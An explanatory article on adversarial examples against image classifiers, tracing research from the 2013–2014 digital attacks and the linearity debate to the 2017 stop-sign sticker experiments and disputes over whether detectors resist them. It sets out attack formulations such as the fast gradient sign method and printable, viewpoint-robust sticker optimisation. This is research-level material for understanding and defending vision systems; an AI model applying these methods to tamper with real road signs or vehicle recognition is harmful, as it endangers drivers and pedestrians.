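# Adversarial perturbations on road signs: why image classifiers are fooled, and whether larger models resist

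## What a road-sign classifier does and what counts as an attack

Any driver can still recognize a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) chose stickers that made a neural network classify such a sign as "Speed Limit 45".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. The alteration is called a perturbation. It can be digital (new pixel values in a stored image) or physical (a change to the object or to the light that falls on it). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class such attacks as evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an evasion attack, the attacker does not interfere with the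 model's training and changes only the input to the trained model. Spam filters faced evasion attacks by 2004, well before anyone tried them on road signs.

Research on road-sign attacks examines whether they work on real signs and on the cars people buy, why trained networks are vulnerable to them, and whether making the networks larger removes the vulnerability.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that much of this research relies on, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. A plain road-sign classifier always gives an answer, so it labels even a photograph of a blank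 wall as some road sign.

Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, shows the arithmetic on an image of four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. For "dog" the classifier has one weight per pixel (1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0) and a constant, 3.2. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the products and the constant gives 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The same calculation gives −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the constant for "ship"), so the classifier labels the image "dog", the class with the highest score.

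A road-sign network repeats this kind of sum in layers. Each layer's results pass through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, before feeding the next layer. One of the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built has three convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the image, followed by a layer much like the one in the Stanford example. This classifier sorts images into 17 common American signs.

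Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training begins with random weights and a large set of images that already carry the right labels. A loss function condenses the network's performance on an image into one number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

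θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and η for the step size. In practice, each step uses the average over a small random batch of images, and training repeats the step until the loss nearly stops falling.

An attacker can use the same calculus but hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead. This gradient shows, for every colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.

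It helps to think of every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The decision boundary is the surface on which two classes tie for the highest score, and an image that crosses it changes its label. In the four-pixel example, subtracting the weights for "cat" from those for "dog" gives the boundary between the two, with a, b, c and d for the pixels:

1.3a + 1.8b + 2.0c − 2.0d + 2.1 = 0

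For the image above, the left-hand side comes to 534.7, far on the dog side of the boundary. Brightening any of the first three pixels moves the image further into that side, and brightening the fourth moves it towards "cat". The boundary is flat because the classifier has a single layer. In a deep network, which has many layers, the boundary bends and is too complicated to write on one line. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images but does not constrain the network's output on images a short distance from them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that networks trained this way often fail on those nearby images.

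### Classifier, detector, car

A classifier identifies which sign an image shows, but something else has to find the sign first. In their main tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph by hand before giving it to the network. A car on the road needs a detector, which takes the whole camera frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, or no boxes. One-stage detectors such as YOLO locate and label objects in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then label them, which is slower but has a reputation for accuracy.

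Vassilev and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than classifiers, because the attacker has to fool the classification in many boxes of different scales at once. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that autonomous vehicles more commonly use detectors than classifiers. A successful attack on a bare classifier is therefore good evidence about neural networks but weaker evidence about autonomous vehicles.

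The detector is only one part of the system in a commercial car. Other software controls what appears on the dashboard and when. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, define traffic sign recognition (TSR) as a system that detects road signs with camera sensors, and they found direct evidence of it at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. In three of the four car models they tested, the system kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed the sign's location.

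European law requires all new vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which gives the driver feedback about the speed limit, from 7 July 2024 (European Commission, 2021). Under the rules of the European Union (2021), the function may draw on cameras, map data and machine learning, but an actual numerical sign at the roadside should take precedence over everything else. The consolidated text from the European Union (2023) distinguishes the "applicable speed limit", which is the legal one, from the "perceived speed limit", which is whatever the system has obtained. An attack on a speed sign tries to make the perceived limit differ from the applicable one. The order of precedence limits how much a map with the correct limit can help, since a car that relies on its camera for the sign has no independent way to know that the camera's reading is wrong. The consequences also depend on the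 driver, who can override the system at any time.

### How much the attacker may change

The definition requires that a person would still give the sign its original label, because otherwise an attacker could paint over the whole sign and claim success. People can't check each of the millions of candidate images an attack algorithm goes through, so researchers instead limit the size of the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε (epsilon).

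The most common cap is on the largest change to any single colour value, a measure called the L-infinity norm. A typical limit is 8/255, which means no value may change by more than 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3 per cent of the range. A mid-grey of 128 may become anything from 120 to 136. But all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change at the same time, and each may go up or down.

The L2 norm instead measures the total change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can spread the change across many pixels or concentrate it in a few. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, and turning one pixel from black to white gives about 1.73. The first change is within the L-infinity budget of 8/255, but the second far exceeds it.

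Stickers fit neither measure well. A patch-limited attack restricts where the change can appear but barely limits its strength. Eykholt and colleagues express the restriction as a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the image. They multiply the perturbation by this mask, which sets it to zero outside the chosen areas. Inside those areas, the colours can be as stark as a printer can make them. Faint colours would probably fail, because a camera across a junction might not register a change of a few steps.

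All of these budgets approximate human judgement, and the approximation can be wrong. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked within the 8/255 budget. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly one in ten, which means those images are not, strictly, adversarial examples. Their human study was small, so the estimate is rough.

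### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to neither the weights nor the gradients. Some black-box attackers can still send images to the model and record its outputs, and with enough outputs they can estimate in which direction to change the pixels. Others cannot query the model at all. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

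An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a different model that they do have, and then try it on the target. The attack transfers if the perturbation also fools the target. Transfer would not obviously work, since the two networks have different weights and often different architectures. Vassilev and colleagues interpret perturbations that fool several architectures at once as a sign that networks trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries.

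Researchers disagree about how much a real attacker would know about a car. Eykholt and colleagues justified their white-box experiments partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's systems and closely approximate the model. Seven years later, Wang and colleagues wrote that no effective general method of doing this exists for commercial sign recognition, and they built their attacks on publicly available surrogate models, one from the YOLO family and one Faster R-CNN. The second position looks like the safer assumption for cars on sale. The white-box setting is still useful for measuring the worst case, which is the main reason Vassilev and colleagues give for studying it.

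Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, that is, when f(x + δ) ≠ y, where f(x) is the classifier's label for image x, δ is the perturbation and y is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) = t, where t is a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "Speed Limit 45". Targeted attacks are harder, and a low targeted success rate can hide dangerous errors, because labeling a stop sign "yield" is dangerous even if the attacker wanted a different label.

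Attacks on detectors can have two further aims. A hiding attack makes the detector return no box for a real sign. An appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign with and without the perturbation from the same distances and angles. They counted only the positions from which the network classified the clean sign correctly, and calculated the share of these where it gave the altered sign the target label. Without this comparison, a sign that the network would have misread anyway, for example from a steep angle, could count as a successful attack.

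Wang and colleagues count success per sign, not per image. Their hiding attack succeeds if the car fails to display the sign when the driver needs it. The two ways of counting can give very different results. If a hiding attack works in nine frames out of ten, its success rate averaged over frames is 90 per cent. But a car that detects the sign in the tenth frame and keeps it in memory will display it, so the attack fails. The same memory helps an appearing attack, which may need the car to detect the fake sign in only one frame.

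Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate need not add up to 100 per cent, because the paired method counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and still classifies 45 of those correctly after an untargeted attack, its robust accuracy is 45 per cent, but the attack success rate is 50 per cent (45 of 90).

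A measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues point out that no one can be certain a given attack has found the most damaging perturbation within the budget, so the true accuracy may be lower than the measured one. Bartoldson and colleagues report their main results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and note that a single attack that needs less computation tends to give accuracies about one percentage point higher. Both of these are strong attacks, and a weak one can overstate a model's accuracy by much more. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that later, stronger attacks broke.

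### Adversarial training

The best-known defence changes the training itself. In adversarial training, each step first attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one nested problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance everything within 8/255. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation in S, and the outer minimum is gradient descent as before, on harder images. Each training step needs new attacks because the weights keep changing. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) estimates that this takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of normal training when each attack takes K steps. The resulting network is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered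 images than an ordinary model, one trained without attacked images. Any guarantee the method offers covers only the perturbations in S, and a sticker that turns a patch of red paint black changes those pixels by far more than 8/255.

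## The first digital attacks, 2013 to 2014, and the arithmetic behind them

### Searching for the smallest change

The first attack on deep image networks had no fixed budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would give each one a different label of their choosing. With δ for the perturbation and t for the chosen label, the problem is:

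minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 size of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t)

The loss term pulls the image towards the label t, the other term penalises large changes, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The attack used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation routine, and searched over values of c for as small a change as possible that still produced the label. The method is slow because every image needs its own search, with many passes through the network.

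They tried the search on networks of very different sizes. The smallest classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel grey images, and some of these networks had no hidden layer. AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network, classified photographs from the large ImageNet collection. QuocNet had about a billion parameters and had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, and they added a simple classifier on top to decide whether a picture showed a car. The search succeeded on every image they tried.

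"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports that changes with an average distortion of 0.0065, on a scale from 0 to 1, made AlexNet classify a varied set of photographs as "ostrich". If that figure is a root mean square per value, as it is in the paper's digit experiments, it equals less than 2 of the 255 colour steps. Fooling a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on digits took more, about 15 steps. Penalising large weights made linear classifiers somewhat harder to fool, raising the distortion needed from 0.062 to 0.14, but their error on clean test digits rose from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

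Random noise was far less damaging. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to some digits with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white. A person could hardly read the results, but the classifier still got 51 per cent right. Perturbations computed for that classifier, about a sixteenth the size of the noise, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested transfer, and found that perturbations made to fool one network sometimes fool another trained on different images. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then gave each network test digits altered by the smallest perturbation that fooled a network trained on the other half. The networks got between 5 and 8 per cent of these wrong, compared with about 2 per cent of clean digits, and random noise of the same size barely raised the clean error.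 When the perturbations were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error across halves rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while noise of that size still caused less than 3 per cent. Later research looked to the training data to explain why the networks share these errors.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial images might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. If so, every image would be close to small regions that the classifier mislabels, but a test set would almost never include an image from one. The analogy does not explain why training would produce such regions.

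### One step along the gradient

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the trouble comes from networks being too close to linear, which is nearly the opposite view. If they were right, an attacker should not need a long search. The gradient at the original image should already give the direction, and one step should be enough:

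x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The last factor keeps only the sign of the pixel gradient for each colour value, +1 or −1. The step therefore moves every value by exactly ε, and the attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range. The attacker can ignore the gradient's size because the L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value by less than ε doesn't allow another to move further. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image.

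The four-pixel classifier from the Stanford course illustrates the step. Its margin for "dog" over "cat" is 534.7, and the pixels' weights in that margin are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0. Lowering each of the first three pixels by one step and raising the fourth by one step reduces the margin by 1.3 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.1. To change the answer to "cat", an attacker would have to move every pixel by more than 75 steps, which anyone would notice.

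On photographs, the change can be far smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The network's label for their picture changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reproduces the figure. The two pictures look the same to a person. But this is a single chosen picture, and error rates over a whole test set are better evidence.

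On the MNIST test set, with ε = 0.25, a ten-class linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The error rate of a simpler classifier that only separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 after preprocessing, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent of the attacked images.

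The MNIST budget, a quarter of the pixel range, is about 64 colour steps, eight times the 8/255 that later became typical. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the attacked digits easily. That is a fair reason to count them as adversarial examples, but because the changes are visible, the MNIST figures are not evidence about invisible ones.

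*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites Kurakin and colleagues' finding that, on ImageNet, the method made the network's first choice wrong for 63 to 69 per cent of images with ε from 2 to 32. Increasing ε sixteenfold hardly raised the error, which is odd if the loss keeps rising linearly.

Goodfellow and colleagues had more direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. They moved an image of a 4 steadily along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the score for each class. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and once the label was wrong it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. Isolated pockets would have produced errors only over short ranges. They also tested an RBF network, a strongly non-linear model whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of attacked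 digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. RBF networks generalise poorly, so they are not a practical remedy.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear score is w·x, where x is the input and w is the list of weights. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who wants to lower the score sets δ = −ε · sign(w), which makes every product in w·δ negative. Nothing cancels, so the score falls by ε × m × n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight.

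An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and each value moves by a single colour step, 1/255, in the worst direction. The score shifts by:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Now toss a coin for each value to decide whether it goes up or down. Most of the products cancel. The sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, and √150,528 is about 388, so the typical shift is:

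388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Both changes move every value by one step, but the worst-case change shifts the score 388 times as far. This figure comes from a simplified example, not from measurements of a real network. Real weights vary in size, and a deep network has no single weight per pixel.

Suppose the score that shifts by 5.9 is the margin between two classes. A network that gives "stop sign" a probability of 99 per cent and "Speed Limit 45" the remaining 1 per cent has a margin of about 4.6. The random change leaves the probability of "stop sign" at 99 per cent, while the worst-case change lowers the margin to −1.3 and the probability to 21 per cent. If each value moved up or down at random, it would have to move by about 388 steps to have the same effect, and the scale has only 255.

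Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar ratio holds for non-linear classifiers. Noise in a random direction must be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, provided the decision boundary curves only slightly near the image. They put the factor at roughly 400 for an ImageNet network. They measured an intermediate case, in which the attacker can choose the worst perturbation only within a randomly drawn set of directions. With a hundredth of the dimensions available, the theory predicts a perturbation √100 = 10 times as large as the unrestricted one, and the measured ratio was about 10.4 for the two ImageNet networks they tested. They show only one example of purely random noise, on a photograph of a cauliflower, so the factor of 400 rests mainly on the theorem.

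The gap also explains why training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random shift of +ε or −ε at every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4 per cent for the ordinary model. Training on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9 per cent. A random shift nearly always does little harm, so the network learns almost nothing from it about the worst case. For the same reason, a sign classifier that handles sensor noise well may have no resistance to an attacker.

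### What linearity leaves unexplained

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, do not dispute the multiplication but object that it leaves out the score, w·x, which is also a sum over n values. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, w·x grows in step with w·δ, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the score.

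They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. They needed an L2 change of 4.6 to make the classifier get 99 per cent of the digits wrong at the small size, and 31 at the large size. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

Newer evidence from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) complicates this. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of neural networks at each size. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell consistently as resolution rose. Both results can be right, because Tanay and Griffin used a linear classifier and enlarged their digits by interpolation, which adds pixels but hardly any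 detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the way the networks are built. Image size probably matters for deep networks, but the linear sum is not enough to explain why.

Tanay and Griffin also built a case where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and at that point a person could not name the class either. The problem is artificial, as they admit, but the model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and many dimensions are not enough on their own to produce adversarial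 examples.

Their alternative explanation is the angle of the boundary. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary, nearly all of them stay on the correct side, so the training loss barely reflects the tilt. But the boundary is now close to the images, and a short step in that direction crosses it. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images. The same geometry implies that the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of its earlier value.

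They produced the tilt on real digits by varying the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training images too closely. With strong regularisation, the boundary between 3s and 7s lay within about 4 degrees of the one halfway between the average 3 and the average 7, and fooling the classifier took a conspicuous change. With very little regularisation, the angle between the two boundaries reached about 83 degrees. The classifier then fitted the training digits almost perfectly, but a faint speckle much like the perturbation on the panda was enough to fool it. Both classifiers are linear, so something other than linearity must determine whether the perturbation is visible.

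Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks have the same defect, but did not test this. They suspected overfitting was the cause. Transfer counts against that explanation, because networks that had each memorised the quirks of different training images should not make the same mistakes. But the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues measured between networks trained on different halves of MNIST was only partial, so overfitting could still be one of several causes.

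Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks that repeat the step, such as PGD, do better than a single step, which the linear account does not explain. If the loss were linear within the budget, a single step would find the worst perturbation and more steps could not improve on it, so the loss must curve even over these short distances. They add that researchers have still not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

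The more modest parts of the linear account hold up. Near an image, a network is close enough to linear that a single gradient often gives a direction that fools it. A worst-case change also affects the output more than a random change of the same size, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of values in the image. Both claims are compatible with a tilted boundary. But linearity makes gradient attacks possible without determining which directions a network is sensitive to, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues. Those directions depend on what the network has learned, and they determine whether an attacker needs only a faint speckle or has to repaint half the image.

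## Stickers on a stop sign, 2017

Someone who wants to interfere with how a car reads signs can usually change only the sign. The car's camera photographs it from varying distances and angles and in varying light, so a pattern computed for one photograph may not work in the next. Eykholt and colleagues looked for a change to the sign that would work under all these conditions.

### One pattern for many photographs

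They started from the kind of sum that Szegedy and colleagues had minimised four years earlier and adapted it to a physical object as follows:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)

As before, δ is the perturbation, t is the target label and L is the loss. The constant λ sets how heavily the sum penalises the size of δ.

M is the mask, which sets the perturbation to zero outside the chosen areas. An attacker needs it because the background behind a sign changes with every viewpoint, so a pattern that relies on background pixels would stop working as the car moves. The mask also shapes the perturbation, and Eykholt and colleagues made theirs resemble graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore. They found that the mask's position affected the success rate, and concluded that changes to some areas of a sign affect the classifier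 more than changes to others.

Sharif and colleagues had devised the non-printability score (NPS) for printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the perturbation, the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce are multiplied, and the score is the sum of these products. If the printer can produce a colour exactly, one of the distances is zero and so is the product. For a printer that can produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the score, a pale grey of 0.9 adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and pure black or white adds zero. Minimising the score therefore steers the pattern towards colours that will look the same on paper as on the screen.

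The last term is the main reason the perturbation works under varied viewing conditions. The images xᵢ are photographs of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light, along with artificial variations in cropping, brightness and geometry. Tᵢ transforms the perturbation to match the sign in image i, so if the sign appears rotated, the perturbation is rotated too. A single δ has to lower the average loss over the whole collection. A detail that helps at 5 feet but hurts at 40 contributes little to that average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work at both distances.

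The resulting stickers are plainly visible and have little in common with the faint speckle that turned a panda into a gibbon.

### Two classifiers, a lab and a car

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained themselves, with full access to the weights. They trained LISA-CNN on LISA, a collection of American road signs. LISA covers 47 kinds of sign, but some have very few examples, so they kept the 17 with the most training images. The network classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, and it reached 95.7 per cent accuracy on its test images. They had no German stop signs for the physical tests, so they replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones from LISA. GTSRB-CNN correctly classified 99.4 per cent of 181 stop-sign photographs of their own.

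In the lab tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign as they drove toward it on a straight track, starting about 250 feet away and travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a real car would probably also sample frames and take a majority vote.

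| Change to the sign | Classifier | Target label | Lab photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
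| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The two figures people usually quote, 100 and 84.8 per cent, come from one sticker design tested on one of the classifiers, LISA-CNN. The 100 per cent figure is based on 15 photographs. Across these, LISA-CNN's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" averaged about 62 per cent, but at 5 feet and 45 degrees it was 37 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for "Stop". The graffiti-like design failed in five of its 15 photographs, and all five were taken from within 10 feet.

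The stickers fooled GTSRB-CNN less often, but its confidence was higher when they did. A small change of viewpoint could undo the effect. GTSRB-CNN classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" with 98 per cent confidence from 15 feet straight ahead, but as "Stop" with 90 per cent confidence from the same distance and 15 degrees to the side.

The careful hand-cropping also helped the attack. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the abstract-sticker photographs semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, targeted success fell to 70 per cent on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still mislabelled the sign in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively, so the less exact crop would have done little to help a car recognise that it needed to stop.

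They also tried the method on objects other than road signs, using Inception-v3, a standard network for ImageNet photographs. With one sticker on a microwave, the network labelled it a phone in 9 of 10 photographs. It labelled a coffee mug with a sticker a cash machine in 10 of 14 photographs and gave a different wrong answer in the other four. The weakness is therefore probably not limited to small sign classifiers. Bayzidi and colleagues (2022) later compared 11 architectures on signs with realistic stickers.

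LISA-CNN may still have been an easy target. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) treats the network as a black box and looks for plain black or white rectangles that cause errors on many different signs when placed in the same position. One or two rectangles were almost always enough, and the most common wrong answer was "pedestrian crossing". Causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one, so this does not explain why the network classified a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". But the baseline in the 2017 tests was a clean sign. If plain rectangles also cause errors, some of the 2017 errors may have come from the presence of any sticker, and only the consistency of the target label shows what the optimisation added.

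### Whether distance defeats the attack

Other researchers doubted that physical attacks would matter on a road. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that perturbations on stop signs lost their effect as the camera moved. They digitally attacked photographs of stop signs with three methods: the fast gradient sign method with a very large budget of 51 colour steps, an iterative version of that method, and L-BFGS. They printed the results on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign, and ran the YOLO detector on the photographs.

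Lu and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stopped working after the images were printed and photographed. It rose from 32 per cent at 0.5 metres to 86 per cent at 1.5 metres for the repeated-step method, and from 51 to 93 per cent for L-BFGS. They also attached printed signs, smaller than a real one, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misidentified the perturbed signs. It labelled one as a sports ball, but in only two frames. They concluded that a car's system would nearly always detect the sign if it used a majority vote over many frames.

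The results are harder to interpret because YOLO missed many signs even without an attack. At 1.5 metres it found only 28 per cent of the clean printed signs, so most signs at that distance could not be used to test the attack. Contrary to the paper's overall finding, fast-gradient patterns computed against a sign classifier were stronger at the greater distance, where YOLO found 7 per cent of the perturbed signs and 30 per cent of the clean ones. At 0.5 metres the figures were 47 and 67 per cent. These patterns were coarser than the rest, and coarse patterns are easier to see from far away. Distance alone therefore does not remove the effect, and each pattern works better at some distances than at others.

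All three methods optimised each pattern for a single view. The experiment therefore showed that a pattern made for one photograph usually fails in others, but not whether someone could make one that worked in most of them. Lu and colleagues raised this question at the end of their paper, and thought that if the answer was no, adversarial examples might be only a curiosity.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave a positive one. Their method, expectation over transformation, uses the same principle as the averaging term in the sticker attack but simulates all the variation. With T for a random transformation, x for the original and x′ for the altered version, they look for the x′ that maximises

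average over T of [ log P(t | T(x′)) − λ · d(T(x′), T(x)) ]

P(t | T(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label after the transformation. The distance d also compares the two versions after the transformation, using a colour space built to match human perception, so it penalises the difference a viewer would see. Each optimisation step draws new random transformations and follows the average gradient.

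For flat images, the transformations were scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and added noise. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tested each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, Inception-v3 gave the altered images the target label 96.4 per cent of the time and the correct label 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the unaltered images.

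For solid objects, the transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. With ten digital models and 20 target labels for each, the average success rate in simulation was 83.4 per cent. The researchers then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten.

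Eykholt and colleagues objected that simulated transformations can miss physical effects, so they included real photographs in their own average. The baseball's lower score is consistent with this objection, but two objects are too few to tell.

For classifiers, the two methods together met the objection about distance and angle, but the perturbations had to be more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work under a wider range of transformations, so a pattern that works along a whole approach road will be more conspicuous than one that works in a single photograph.

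### Classifiers and detectors

The debate then shifted from viewpoint to the type of network. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers gave no detection rates because they considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

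Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why the attack fooled a classifier but not a detector. Cropping the sign tightly and resizing it to a standard format removes most of the effect of distance and slant before the image reaches the classifier. The crops were only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to overcome, while each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64. A detector also places its boxes imprecisely, which shifts the pattern inside the box, and it processes the sign's surroundings as well. Lu and colleagues added that nobody needs a classifier for neatly cropped road signs except as part of a detector, so they saw no particular threat in an attack on such a classifier.

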